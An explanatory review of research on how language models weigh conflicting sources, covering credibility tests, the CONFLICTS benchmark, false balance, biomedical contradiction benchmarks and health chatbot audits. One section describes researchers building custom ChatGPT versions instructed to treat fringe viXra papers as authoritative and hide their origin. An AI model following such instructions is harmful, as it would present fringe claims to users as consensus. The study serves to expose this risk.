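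Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Extra training worked better, and together with a prompt about credibility it reduced the effect of repetition in one small model by up to 79% while preserving most of its preferences among sources. Schuster and colleagues tested only forced choices between invented facts, without step-by-step reasoning, so a current chatbot that reasons about real pages may do better.

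Reasoning did help in *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025). The paper gave models documents about fictional agencies, crimes and disasters, written in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, then asked them factual questions. When a good source contradicted a bad one, reasoning models usually chose the good one. But when the only relevant document was untrustworthy, every model used it more than 35% of the time, and most used it almost every time, despite instructions to ignore such sources and say "I don't know". The same models could correctly say which sources were better when asked directly, but they didn't act on that judgement. They included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, all of which now have successors.

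*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists how a system should choose between conflicting sources as its first open question. The paper proposes asking a model the same question with a genuine update, with a plausible but false one, and with too little evidence to decide. The model should change its answer only for the genuine update. Without the false updates, a test can't distinguish a model that has become better at judging sources from one that has become easier to persuade. Recognising why the retrieved pages disagree is a related skill that needs separate tests.

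### Chatbots given fringe physics

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, wanted to show how easily someone could make a chatbot present fringe science as mainstream. They built two custom versions of ChatGPT on the GPT-5.1 model without retraining it. One answered questions about gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime that physicists first detected in 2015. The other covered the fine-structure constant, a number that describes the strength of the electromagnetic force. Physicists can measure this number very precisely but don't know why it has the value it does.

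Each fringe chatbot received ten papers from viXra, a website for alternative views that standard physics repositories rarely carry. Its instructions were to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject. Two physicists on the team asked 11 questions and marked the answers out of ten. Standard ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, and the fringe chatbots between 0 and 2.

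The fringe answers were fluent and detailed, but wrong about what physicists think. When asked whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, the chatbot replied that authors "across the literature" consistently interpret it that way. But that literature was only its ten papers, which offered ten different explanations, including the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime and the mathematics of chaos. One of the papers predicted a value of about 1/136.85, while the measured value is about 1/137.04.

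The team members who weren't physicists said they couldn't have spotted the problem without help. An answer can therefore sound expert while describing a consensus that doesn't exist, and readers can't tell from its fluency where the claims came from. But the researchers didn't test members of the public, so the study doesn't measure how many readers the answers would fool.

It is also weak evidence against ordinary models. The fringe chatbots were following instructions, and standard ChatGPT gave largely correct answers to the same questions. No chatbot received the papers without the instructions, so the papers' own influence is unknown. Collins and colleagues think ordinary models usually give mainstream answers on technical subjects because most web writing on those subjects is mainstream. They think a change in the balance of online discussion could change the answers. That fits what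 ElephantBench found about frequency, but their experiment didn't test it.

Most of the 11 questions also had well-established answers. The physicists' own answer to whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, though, was "we don't know yet". Standard ChatGPT said that nobody had explained the constant yet but that it was likely to follow from a deeper theory. One physicist gave this answer 10 out of 10 and the other gave it 6.

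## Can models tell what kind of disagreement they are looking at?

*Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* found that Google searches can return conflicting pages for as many as a quarter of unambiguous questions.

The right answer depends on why the pages disagree, so Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS to test whether models can recognise the type of conflict and respond suitably. It contains 458 queries of five types, each with about nine search results.

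| Type | Queries | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt |
| Complementary information | 115 | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the answers without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally |
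| Outdated information | 62 | How many people have been on the International Space Station? | Prefer the newest answer, perhaps mentioning older ones |
| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the false source |

Sources that offer complementary information only appear to conflict, because they answer different readings of the question. If a user asks for the biggest airport, the largest by land area is in Saudi Arabia and the busiest is in Atlanta, so a good answer gives both.

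An answer can wrongly suggest that sources disagree without inventing anything. In the space station query, the pages gave different visitor totals because they came from different years. A poor answer reported 258 visitors as of May 2022, then added that other sources put the figure above 260, as if the sources disagreed. A good answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and listed the older figures with their dates.

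### How the researchers labelled the conflicts

Cattan and colleagues took the queries from five existing collections that seemed likely to produce conflicts, so the mix of types doesn't reflect ordinary searches. For each result they kept the title, the snippet and the most relevant passage of the page. The snippets alone could be misleading. Results for "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full pages showed that these referred to different events in the company's history.

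Two annotators with training in linguistics labelled each query independently, then discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They could look at short answers that a Gemini model had drawn from each page, but were told to disregard any that seemed invented. If a query had one correct answer, the annotators wrote it down. They could also label a conflict "other", but never did.

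### How often models recognise the type

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model that Cattan and colleagues tested, named the right type of conflict for 65.3% of the queries. Always guessing "no conflict" would be right for 35%.

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test with the same instructions. It set aside 52 queries to choose settings and reported results on the other 406. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% and the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%. The older model scored lower than in the original study even on the full set of queries, perhaps because Google had changed the model since.

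More thinking didn't help. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0% at its lowest thinking level and 66.7% at its default. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped to 57.9% with thinking on, although that drop could be chance. Reasoning did help models choose good sources over bad ones in Ahdritz and Kleiman's experiment, so it may be more useful for comparing two sources than for working out how nine are related.

People seem to find the task easier than models do. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the same five types in a new benchmark, and the benchmark's reviewers agreed on the type about 95% of the time. The reviewers labelled different queries from the models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that ambiguous categories explain only some of the models' errors.

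Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 decision models, which choose among fixed options without writing text. These are much cheaper than ordinary language models, and most did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then tried replacing the single choice among five types with five yes-or-no questions. One was whether all the different answers in the results could be correct at once, which is close to the test Cattan and colleagues recommend for spotting an apparent conflict.

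Every decision model did worse with the yes-or-no questions. Jev 1.13 classified rival answers as ones that could all be correct almost as readily when they conflicted as when they were compatible. It labelled 89 of the 102 queries with conflicting opinions or findings as complementary. A chatbot that relied on those labels would blend the rival views, and its user might never learn about the dispute. Jev did far better on the same queries when it chose directly from the five types, so its mistakes came largely from how the researchers asked and combined the questions.

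Shuffling the search results also changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's label for 9.4% of queries, compared with 3.4% when the researchers repeated the same request. Removing the publication dates made no measurable difference to its accuracy. Khatri and colleagues think the models recognise outdated pages from their content, such as the word "former" or figures that don't match.

### Spotting a false source

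The benchmark has too few cases of misinformation to test whether models recognise it, so Khatri and colleagues made some. They took 96 queries whose results agreed and, for each one, changed the answer on one page to a plausible wrong one. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets of results as misinformation, and wrongly gave that label to 3% of the originals.

That was a fairly easy case because the other relevant pages still agreed with one another. But a fringe claim may appear on several pages, often in the style of a scientific paper. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to this harder case in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*. For part of their benchmark, they took scientific claims with evidence from real research abstracts and had GPT-5 write opposing evidence in a matching style, including citations. Across all the benchmark's misinformation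 questions, GPT-5 chose the right answer 61.5% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 54.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 38.6%. All three models now have successors, but the results suggest that models have difficulty when a false source looks as scholarly as a true one.

### Does knowing the type improve the answer?

Cattan and colleagues also had models write answers under several conditions. In one, the model received only the query and the search results. In another, it first predicted the type of conflict and then used that prediction to write its answer. In a third, the researchers told it the true type. Another model then judged whether each answer handled the conflict in the way its type required, and it matched human judgements on 89% of a sample of 100.

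The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, gave the right kind of answer.

| Type of conflict | No type given | Type predicted first | True type given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

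The model did worst on conflicting opinions and findings. In a sample of these failures that Cattan and colleagues read, it either gave only one view or strongly favoured one. On queries with no conflict, it often hedged unnecessarily or mentioned other possible answers. Predicting the type of conflict first doubled its score on disputes but slightly lowered its score when there was no conflict, probably because wrong predictions led it to hedge.

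For complementary information, the usual mistake was to give only one of the correct answers. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) had already found this in *Who's Who* with people who share a name. Given pages about three men called George Washington, a model should report that one was a president, one an inventor and one a jazz trombonist. The largest Qwen model they tested found 96% of the answers when given one page at a time, but gave a complete answer only 28% of the time when given all the pages for a name together. That model is long out of date, and a Llama model from the same year gave complete answers 84% of the time.

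Cattan and colleagues found that telling models the true type of disagreement improved their behaviour by about 24 percentage points across all the models tested. Khatri and colleagues found a gain of only 7.4 points, from 87.9% to 95.3%, but their judge was more lenient, which left less room for improvement. On conflicting opinions and findings, it passed 82.4% of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote without being told the type, compared with 36.2% in Cattan and colleagues' study. The 36.2% figure is for the model's reasoning mode and the 82.4% figure isn't, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

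Neither study gave its judge the search results. With only the query, the type and the answer, a judge can't check whether the answer left out a view or gave one stray page as much space as the other eight. Predicted types raised the score by 3.7 points with Khatri and colleagues' main judge but made no significant difference with a second judge.

People don't always agree about this either. Mishra and colleagues had human reviewers judge whether answers suited the type of conflict. The reviewers' agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.67, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while the model judges' agreement with the humans was only 0.41. Mishra and colleagues had also trained four models to work out the type before answering, and giving those models the true type added only about one point. Knowing why sources conflict probably helps a model answer well, but the size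 of the benefit varies across these studies.

### What the types leave out

Because CONFLICTS classifies documents rather than experts, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could tell consensus from fringe dissent.

Another reason is that only five of the 458 queries involve misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most of it out of their top results. Their example is a wrong date for a television series, an ordinary error that no movement promotes. Mishra and colleagues' benchmark has more misinformation cases, but still few, at 37 out of 736.

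It can also be hard to say what counts as misinformation. The instructions for classifying the conflict use the capital of Israel as an example, with Jerusalem as the correct answer and Tel Aviv as the false one. Israel's government sits in Jerusalem and calls it the capital, but most countries don't recognise it as such. The dispute is partly over what makes a city a capital and who gets to decide, so calling either answer false hides the disagreement. Khatri and colleagues copied these instructions word for word to keep their results comparable.

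The annotators' training also matters. Someone trained in linguistics can tell that two pages contradict each other, but telling whether specialists are divided usually requires knowledge of the subject. For example, one page called fasting an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, while another advised people with diabetes in general against it. The annotators labelled this a conflict of opinions or research outcomes. A diabetes specialist might agree, or might say that fasting suits some patients and endangers others, in which case the pages would not really conflict. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their labels describe the supplied evidence, "not world truth".

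The benchmark's most serious omission is that it doesn't measure how many experts hold each view. Under its rules, if the pages report conflicting findings, the answer should summarise both sides neutrally, whether specialists split 50 to 50 or 97 to 3. Cattan and colleagues write that answers should cover the "authoritative perspectives" in the sources, which would allow a model to exclude a fringe page. But the benchmark doesn't record which perspectives are authoritative, so it can't reward a model for distinguishing them from fringe ones.

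Suppose 97 of 100 toxicologists think a food additive is safe at normal doses, while three argue from rat studies that it causes cancer. Alarming pages attract readers, so a search returns five pages on each side. An annotator who isn't a toxicologist sees research cited on both sides and reasonably labels the query "conflicting opinions or research outcomes". Here is how the benchmark would treat two possible answers.

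| | Divided answer | Weighted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Researchers disagree about whether the additive is safe. Some studies found no harm, while others found tumours in rats. | Almost certainly yes. Nearly all toxicologists consider it safe at normal doses, though a few point to tumours in rats given very large ones. |
| Do the search results support it? | Yes | Only if one of them reports what toxicologists think |
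| Does it treat the conflict as required? | Yes | Probably not, because it favours one side |
| Does it describe expert opinion accurately? | No | Yes |

The divided answer would do well on every measure and still be false balance. The benchmark checks correctness only for types with a single correct answer, so that check wouldn't catch the error. The weighted answer would probably lose marks for favouring one view, one of the faults Cattan and colleagues found in Gemini's answers. Favouring one view is a fault when experts are evenly split, but here it would be accurate.

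The three toxicologists are relevant experts who argue from evidence, so theirs is a minority position. Labelling their claim as misinformation would mean ignoring it, which would overstate the consensus. That label suits fringe dissent, and it would produce a good answer about vaccines and autism. None of the scheme's five types is for answers that should mention a view while making clear that few experts hold it.

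Even for vaccines and autism, a model's answer would depend heavily on how it labeled the disagreement between the WHO review and the CDC's rewritten page. If it treated the two as conflicting research, it would present a debate. If it treated one as outdated, it would favor the newer page, which could well be the CDC's. It would reach the right answer only if it labeled the disagreement as misinformation.

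Later work has mostly kept the emphasis on balance. Mishra and colleagues tell models not to take sides unless the evidence clearly favours one, which at least allows a lopsided answer, but that evidence is whatever the search returned. In the benchmark from Yang, Liu and colleagues, models must write summaries that present every stance without privileging any, and are scored on how evenly each summary draws on its documents. If most of the documents repeated a fringe claim, a summary could score well by giving most of its space to that claim.

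Some designers build balance into the search. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, propose software that sorts the retrieved documents by stance and passes the model two that support a claim, two that oppose it and one that is neutral. They intend it for controversial questions with no generally accepted answer, where it would stop someone from biasing the answer by flooding the collection with one side's arguments. On the food additive, though, it would pass the model as many documents supporting the view of three toxicologists as supporting the view of the other 97.

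## Can models explain why research findings differ?

Colistin is an antibiotic that doctors reserve for infections that resist most others. To judge whether it will work, a laboratory finds the lowest concentration that stops a patient's bacteria from growing and compares it with a cutoff called a breakpoint. In *BioDivergence*, Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026) give an example of two conflicting claims about a breakpoint of 2 milligrams per litre, though they cite no actual studies for it. One claim is that the breakpoint correctly identifies susceptible samples of the hospital bacterium *Acinetobacter baumannii* in Greek intensive care units. The other is that it misclassified 30% of the resistant samples in a Thai study. They argue that a useful model would point out that the studies differ in geography, bacterial strains and laboratory method, instead of just reporting a contradiction.

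Any of these might be the reason. But the studies would come from different countries whether or not geography mattered, so that difference is hardly evidence that it did. One laboratory could find out more by testing bacteria from both countries in the same way. If the breakpoint still failed only on the Thai bacteria, the strains would be the likely reason. If the gap disappeared, the original laboratories' methods would be suspect.

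A simpler explanation, which isn't on the list, is that the Greek claim, read literally, concerns susceptible bacteria and the Thai claim concerns resistant ones. Even within one hospital, a breakpoint can correctly classify every susceptible sample and still miss 30% of the resistant ones. Both claims could then be true everywhere, and the difference between them would not depend on the country.

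An explanation for why studies disagree is plausible if the studies really differ in the way it describes and that difference could have produced the conflicting results. It is demonstrated when someone changes only that factor and the disagreement shrinks or disappears. Most tests of language models require only a plausible explanation.

### Naming what differs between two abstracts

Hossain and colleagues' benchmark contains 11,865 pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. Software collected 202,180 abstracts, extracted about 528,000 claims, and looked for pairs that covered similar subjects but seemed to disagree. For each pair, a model has to classify the conflict as one of six types, list the factors that differ, pick the most important one, and write a short explanation.

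| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No conflict | The claims are compatible or answer different questions |
| Direct contradiction | The claims can't both be true under the same conditions |
| Contextual contradiction | The claims seem to conflict, but a difference between the studies explains it |
| Underspecified apparent contradiction | The abstracts leave out details needed to tell |
| Evidence insufficiency | The evidence is too weak to support a judgement |
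| Unresolved scientific controversy | Many studies have repeatedly produced contradictory findings |

"Contextual contradiction" is another term for the apparent conflict described in earlier sections. The 13 factors that might explain one are the people studied, place, period, laboratory method, study design, dose or treatment, disease subtype, strain, genetic background, clinical setting, type of sample, outcome measured, and an unknown factor.

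This scheme is more demanding than the five types in CONFLICTS because models must give a reason as well as a label. But the benchmark has enough examples to test only "no conflict" and "contextual contradiction" reliably. An older version had only seven direct contradictions among its 2,500 test pairs. A good score therefore can't show that a model recognises an unresolved controversy, the type closest to a contested question.

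The researchers trained a small reference model on the benchmark, and it identified the right type for 69.3% of the test pairs. Its F1 score on contextual contradictions was 0.40. F1 combines the share of these contradictions that a model detects with the share of its detections that are correct, so a model with 40% on both would score 0.40. Mistral-7B, a small general-purpose model without this training, had an accuracy of 55.2% and an F1 of 0.39.

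Accuracy is a poor measure of how well models detect conflicting findings. On the older version of the test, a model that always answered "no conflict" would be right 71.3% of the time. In addition, 93.6% of that version's test pairs included at least one abstract from the training set. The reference model's F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.40 when the researchers removed this overlap, so some of its apparent skill probably came from memorization.

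Models did much worse at naming the factors. On the version without the leak, the reference model's average F1 across the nine most common factors was 0.17. On the older version, it picked the most important factor 56.1% of the time, but always naming the most common one would have been right 55.2% of the time. Mistral-7B was right 18.7% of the time.

Another test on the older version suggests that the reference model hardly used these details. The researchers edited the place, period, laboratory method, patients or outcome in each pair. The model changed its label for the same 4.6% of pairs no matter which detail was edited. Some edits shouldn't have changed the label, but a model that based its label on the stated differences would probably have responded differently to different edits.

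All these systems are far smaller than current chatbots, which might do much better. It would be hard to tell from this benchmark, however, because no panel of experts decided the correct answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote most of the labels, and simple rules supplied some of those used for training. As a check, Hossain and colleagues had a Llama model label 1,000 of the pairs again. The two models agreed on 64% of them, but most pairs fall into one category, so they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. Their kappa, or agreement beyond chance, was:

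(0.64 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.20

That is low, but the comparison was unfair because Llama was given only the claims, without the abstracts. Hossain and colleagues say that the check doesn't validate the labels, and they have no expert judgements to validate them with. The scores therefore measure agreement with another small model, which may have been wrong.

The labelling rules also introduce bias. Ambiguous cases default to "contextual contradiction" if the text mentions a concrete difference between the studies. Any two studies differ in some way, so a real conflict between a Greek study and a Thai one could easily be attributed to the difference in country. Llama classified findings as direct contradictions substantially more often than Qwen did. This is consistent with Qwen's labels missing some, but Llama may have been wrong instead. A chatbot trained on labels like these could learn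 to present real disagreements between experts as merely apparent.

### When the expected answer gets in the way

Before a model can explain why two findings differ, it has to identify which findings to compare. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) separates that step from the reasoning that follows it.

Suppose three laboratories, A, B and C, repeat some of one another's experiments, and a copying accident then swaps increases and decreases throughout some laboratories' records. If A and B report the same direction on a shared experiment, the accident must have affected both or neither. If B and C also agree, A and C should agree too. If they don't, no answer about which records were reversed can fit all three comparisons, and the best answer is the one that fits the most.

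The real puzzles each had 12 laboratories and 24 clues. One answer fitted 23 clues, another fitted 22, and no other fitted more than 21. Models received the clues either as bare logical statements or as 44 short laboratory reports, with no indication of which reports described the same experiment.

In one set of reports, the rival answer matched what a biologist would expect. In another, the researchers removed that advantage by reversing the result in both reports of selected experiments. This didn't affect the logic, because two laboratories that agree a gene's activity fell will still agree if both results are changed to a rise.

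The table shows how often each model found the best-supported answer across 48 puzzles.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clues stated directly | 90% | 96% |
| Reports in which the rival fits expected biology | 65% | 27% |
| Reports in which neither answer fits better | 77% | 79% |
| Rival fits expected biology, plus a request to put the problem in formal terms | 88% | 44% |
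| The same, plus a sentence saying that two laboratories ran each experiment | 85% | 92% |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the logic but often chose the biologically expected answer. It picked the rival in 34 of the 48 puzzles when biology favoured it, and in only one when biology didn't. The difference for GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be chance. Four other models also did better when biology didn't favour the rival. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from no correct answers to 33.

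Relying on expectations can be reasonable. A reviewer who reads that a familiar drug did the opposite of what it usually does should suspect an error in the report. So Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that following the clues is more scientifically correct. But the instructions for these puzzles allowed for only one faulty comparison, and the rival answer conflicted with two clues.

The experiment can't show where Claude went wrong, because the researchers saw only its final answers. Claude may have failed to match the reports, or matched them correctly and then relied on the biology. Adding the sentence about paired experiments raised its score from 44% to 92%, even though the sentence didn't say which reports belonged together, so matching was probably part of the problem. The reports were also artificial, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped write the underlying experiments and proposed which results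 counted as expected.

The same problem can arise in a real literature review. If most studies find that a treatment works, a model may discount a well-supported exception by attributing it to differences in patients or dose. That explanation could be right, but the model might give it only because it leaves the expected answer intact.

### Explanations that experts find convincing

In *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's o3 model to explain conflicts among experiments in management, psychology and education. Their software finds these conflicts in four steps.

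1. It converts a description of each experiment's treatment and outcome into a list of numbers, so that similar experiments have similar lists.
2. For a chosen experiment, it looks for a weighted mix of earlier ones that closely resembles it. If no mix comes close, it treats the experiment as filling a gap in the research.
3. It predicts the result by averaging the earlier effects with the same weights. If three experiments had effects of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, the prediction would be 0.28.
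4. If the actual effect goes in the opposite direction, it reports a conflict, and o3 proposes a reason.

Conflicts were rare. In management and psychology, the software predicted the right direction for all 59 experiments that closely resembled earlier ones. The researchers found no conflicts in those fields until they relaxed their standard of resemblance by half, which produced 13. These 13 involve studies that would normally be too different to compare, so some may be only apparent conflicts. The researchers found another 12 conflicts in education under the original standard.

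Four doctoral students in social science studied each case and wrote their own explanation before seeing o3's. On average, they judged that the two explanations broadly agreed in 61.5% of the management and psychology cases and 80.6% of the education cases. The students often found o3's explanation more explicit about the mechanism.

These results are encouraging, but they measure whether an explanation sounds right to specialists. The students compared o3's answers with their own, which may have made them generous about what counted as a match. The students and o3 had also learned from much the same research, so in Goldman's terms their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be.

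In one case, a job candidate's age helped or hurt their chances of being recommended for hire, depending on what the department valued and whether its members cooperated or competed.

| Department values | Members cooperate | Members compete |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | Older candidates do worse | Older candidates do better |
| Stability | Older candidates do better | Older candidates do worse |

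A summary that covered only one of these two features would miss the pattern. One human expert didn't notice it, and another suggested that the industry might matter, which explained only part of the disagreement. o3 described the whole pattern and named its explanation "Stereotype Fit–Context Alignment". The experts judged the explanation plausible and useful.

It is less clear whether o3 worked this explanation out itself. The finding about creative, competitive departments comes from a 2015 paper by Sun Young Lee and colleagues, subtitled *Integrating Stereotype Fit and Interdependence Theories*. o3's name for its explanation is so similar to this subtitle that the model may have been recalling a published theory. That would still help a reader, but it would be little evidence of whether the model could explain a new conflict.

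o3 also suggested that older candidates benefit when competition is about accountability for results, while younger ones benefit when it is about speed. An experiment could test this by changing how the job description presents the competition. Until someone runs it, the reason is only plausible. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, describing this part of their system as "a generator, not a verifier" and warning that "ratification is not validation".

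Experts sometimes thought there was nothing to explain. In one case, an experiment found that unempowering help from a coworker had the opposite effect to the empowering help tested in earlier experiments. o3 proposed a broader theory of threats and benefits to reconcile the findings. An expert replied that opposite kinds of help had produced opposite effects through the same mechanism, so the theory added nothing. Four other cases were similar. A model asked to reconcile two findings will usually offer a theory, even when a plain description of the two studies would be enough.

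### Physicists' opinions or the literature's emphasis?

The systems described so far explain conflicts between a few studies at a time. Cheng and colleagues tried to map the dispute about superconductivity across a whole literature. They found 179,538 publications from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, which left 17,937. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then scored each paper from 0 to 5 for its support of each of the nine mechanisms, guided by about 25 examples prepared by experts. Only 5,446 papers, or 30%, supported any mechanism, and those papers supported 1.8 mechanisms on average.

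Because the study counted papers, a physicist with 20 highly cited papers counts 20 times, while a physicist who has thought carefully about the question but published little on it may not count at all. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate a paper's findings from its authors' interpretation of them. It also can't distinguish citations that support a paper from those that criticise it.

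The researchers checked informally that the patterns matched what specialists already know, but didn't survey physicists or score their results against expert judgements. For example, they found that support for explanations based on spin liquids, an exotic magnetic state, has declined in recent decades, as specialists would expect. They also mention that complete agreement is hard to reach even among themselves.

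One of their analyses suggests that the method measures emphasis. They multiplied each paper's scores by its number of citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques. The factor shrinks by about 5% for each year since a technique first appeared, so a 20-year-old technique gets 37% of the weight of a new one. With these weights, crystal vibrations lost support relative to other explanations of superconductivity in single-element materials, even though they are the textbook explanation.

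Cheng and colleagues think the change may reveal new interpretations that the simple count misses. Another possible cause is that physicists no longer need to write papers defending a settled explanation, while those who study unusual alternatives use newer techniques. In that case, the weighted scores would show where recent research is most active rather than what physicists believe.

The stability tests don't resolve this. The researchers took 50 random papers, reworded the instructions and the abstracts, varied the randomness of the output, and tried five OpenAI models. The overall pattern of scores changed little, and the biggest differences were between models. But if 30% of papers support a mechanism, only about 15 of the 50 would, and much of the agreement would have been on scores of zero. Models from one company may also make the same mistakes, so they could agree on wrong scores.

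The map does offer possible reasons for the dispute. Papers that support antiferromagnetic fluctuations, in which neighbouring electrons' magnetism points in opposite directions, rely heavily on neutron scattering. Papers that support nematic fluctuations, in which electrons favour one direction in the crystal, often use a technique that measures the energy and direction of electrons knocked out by light. Physicists may disagree because they use different instruments, or they may choose instruments that suit the mechanism they already suspect. For example, neutron scattering is good at detecting magnetism, so a physicist who suspects magnetism has good reason to use it. The map would show the same link between method and mechanism in either case.

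Guo and colleagues compared models with experts on the same subject. Twelve specialists wrote 67 questions with answers, then graded responses from six systems without knowing which system wrote each one. One question asked for evidence that copper-oxide superconductors have a quantum critical point, a transition between two states of matter at absolute zero. The specialists expected ten kinds of evidence, but even the best responses from these 2024 systems covered only a few. The study graded how well models explained the evidence but didn't test whether they could estimate how many physicists favour each mechanism.

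### Changing one thing at a time

Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, used AI agents to test whether a difference in method changes a result. An agent here is a language model that can write and run code. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to reproduce 20 published papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. Most of the failures came from problems with the data, such as records that are no longer available, and about 11% from the agent's own mistakes.

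The researchers also had agents study the same 20 questions independently, and GPT-5.6 Sol compared their reports with the papers. The model was told that the text of two reports can show that the analyses used different patients, definitions or methods, but usually can't show that this caused the conclusions to differ. Other studies tend to blur this distinction. One label the model could assign to a possible reason for a disagreement means "documented difference, causal role unproven".

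This instruction is good, but the study provides little evidence of how well a model follows it. The model had to give reasons only when two reports reached different conclusions or couldn't be compared. It found no contradiction in the main conclusions of the 39 reports it could compare, and the remaining report covered different years.

Another part of the study goes beyond comparing texts. It tests an analytical choice as follows:

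1. An agent runs the original analysis unchanged and checks that it gives the published result.
2. It copies the code and changes one choice, such as which tumours to include, along with any calculations that depend on it.
3. It runs the new version and compares the results.

If the conclusion changes, the choice demonstrably affects it. A person could do the same, but an agent can try many more alternatives.

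The agents fully reproduced 579 findings and then tested them using both this procedure and a less structured one. They reported a potentially serious problem with 55 of the findings, or 9.5%. For 41 of those 55, only one of the six agents tested reported such a problem. One of the researchers, who has medical expertise, examined ten cases in depth. Nine turned out not to be serious problems, and one needs further review.

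Even when an agent shows that a choice in the analysis changes a result, an expert still needs to judge whether that choice is sound. A paper on bone cancer reported that patients diagnosed in the 2000s and 2010s did not have a significantly lower risk of dying from the disease than those diagnosed in the 1990s. An agent changed the rule for selecting bone tumours, which added 3,974 records and made the improvement significant for both later periods. But the reviewer thought the new rule was probably harder to defend, because the extra records changed which diseases the study covered.

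Suppose two teams had published those conflicting results. A model could explain exactly why they differed but still be wrong to call the question contested, because one team had probably included the wrong patients. The explanation would help a reader only if it also included the rule for selecting patients that specialists consider appropriate.

This kind of test changes one choice at a time, so it can miss interactions between choices. It also requires the original data, which many researchers can't share. The 20 papers mostly report cancer rates and survival, and Liu and colleagues found them less sensitive to analytical choices than the social-science datasets in other studies. Agents might therefore find more serious problems elsewhere.

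Code can't settle every disagreement. If nobody tested the Thai bacteria in the Greek laboratory, reanalyzing the Greek and Thai results can't show how the bacteria would have behaved there. A chatbot that has only the published papers can still describe the difference accurately if its wording matches the evidence.

| Evidence available | What an answer could say |
|---|---|
| The papers describe different strains | "The two studies tested different strains." |
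| Other research shows that strains can affect this test | "Differences between the strains may explain the results." |
| One laboratory tested both sets of bacteria in the same way, and the gap remained | "The difference probably comes from the bacteria, not the laboratories' methods." |
| The gap disappeared when that laboratory compared the same strains from both countries | "The mix of strains explains the difference." |

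## Do chatbots keep consensus and fringe claims apart in practice?

Most of the tests in the last three sections gave a model documents or asked it for a label. Audits are closer to ordinary use. Researchers ask a chatbot questions, sometimes posing as a skeptical user, and grade its answers.

### Health questions written to invite bad answers

In February 2025 Nicholas Tiller and six colleagues asked five popular chatbots 50 questions each, ten on each of five subjects: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Their paper appeared in the medical journal *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Two experts on each subject rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The raters also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims,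 according to BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*.

The experts found nothing wrong with 126 of the 250 answers. They rated 75 somewhat problematic and 49 highly problematic, a combined 49.6%. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, followed by athletic performance and stem cells.

Open-ended questions, which usually called for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. Some of the questions quoted in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) suggest why. "Does 5G cause cancer?" has a correct answer and will have appeared many times in a chatbot's training data. "Which supplements are best for overall health?" presupposes that some supplements are worth buying, and a chatbot that accepts this premise will recommend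 a few.

The ranking of subjects also fits the earlier findings about training text. Health agencies and journalists have published thousands of pages rejecting myths about vaccines, while much of the writing on diets and supplements comes from people who sell them. But the audit wasn't designed to test that explanation, and the subjects also differ in the kind of question asked. The list included both a settled question, whether hepatitis B vaccines work, and a forecast, whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon.

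An answer could earn a bad rating for an error or an omission as well as for false balance, so 49.6% is not the rate of false balance. The paper mentions "hedging language that provided false balance between scientific and non-scientific information", in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers*. But the researchers also found that the chatbots consistently sounded certain and offered few caveats. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 attempts. Both refusals came from Meta's chatbot, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments.

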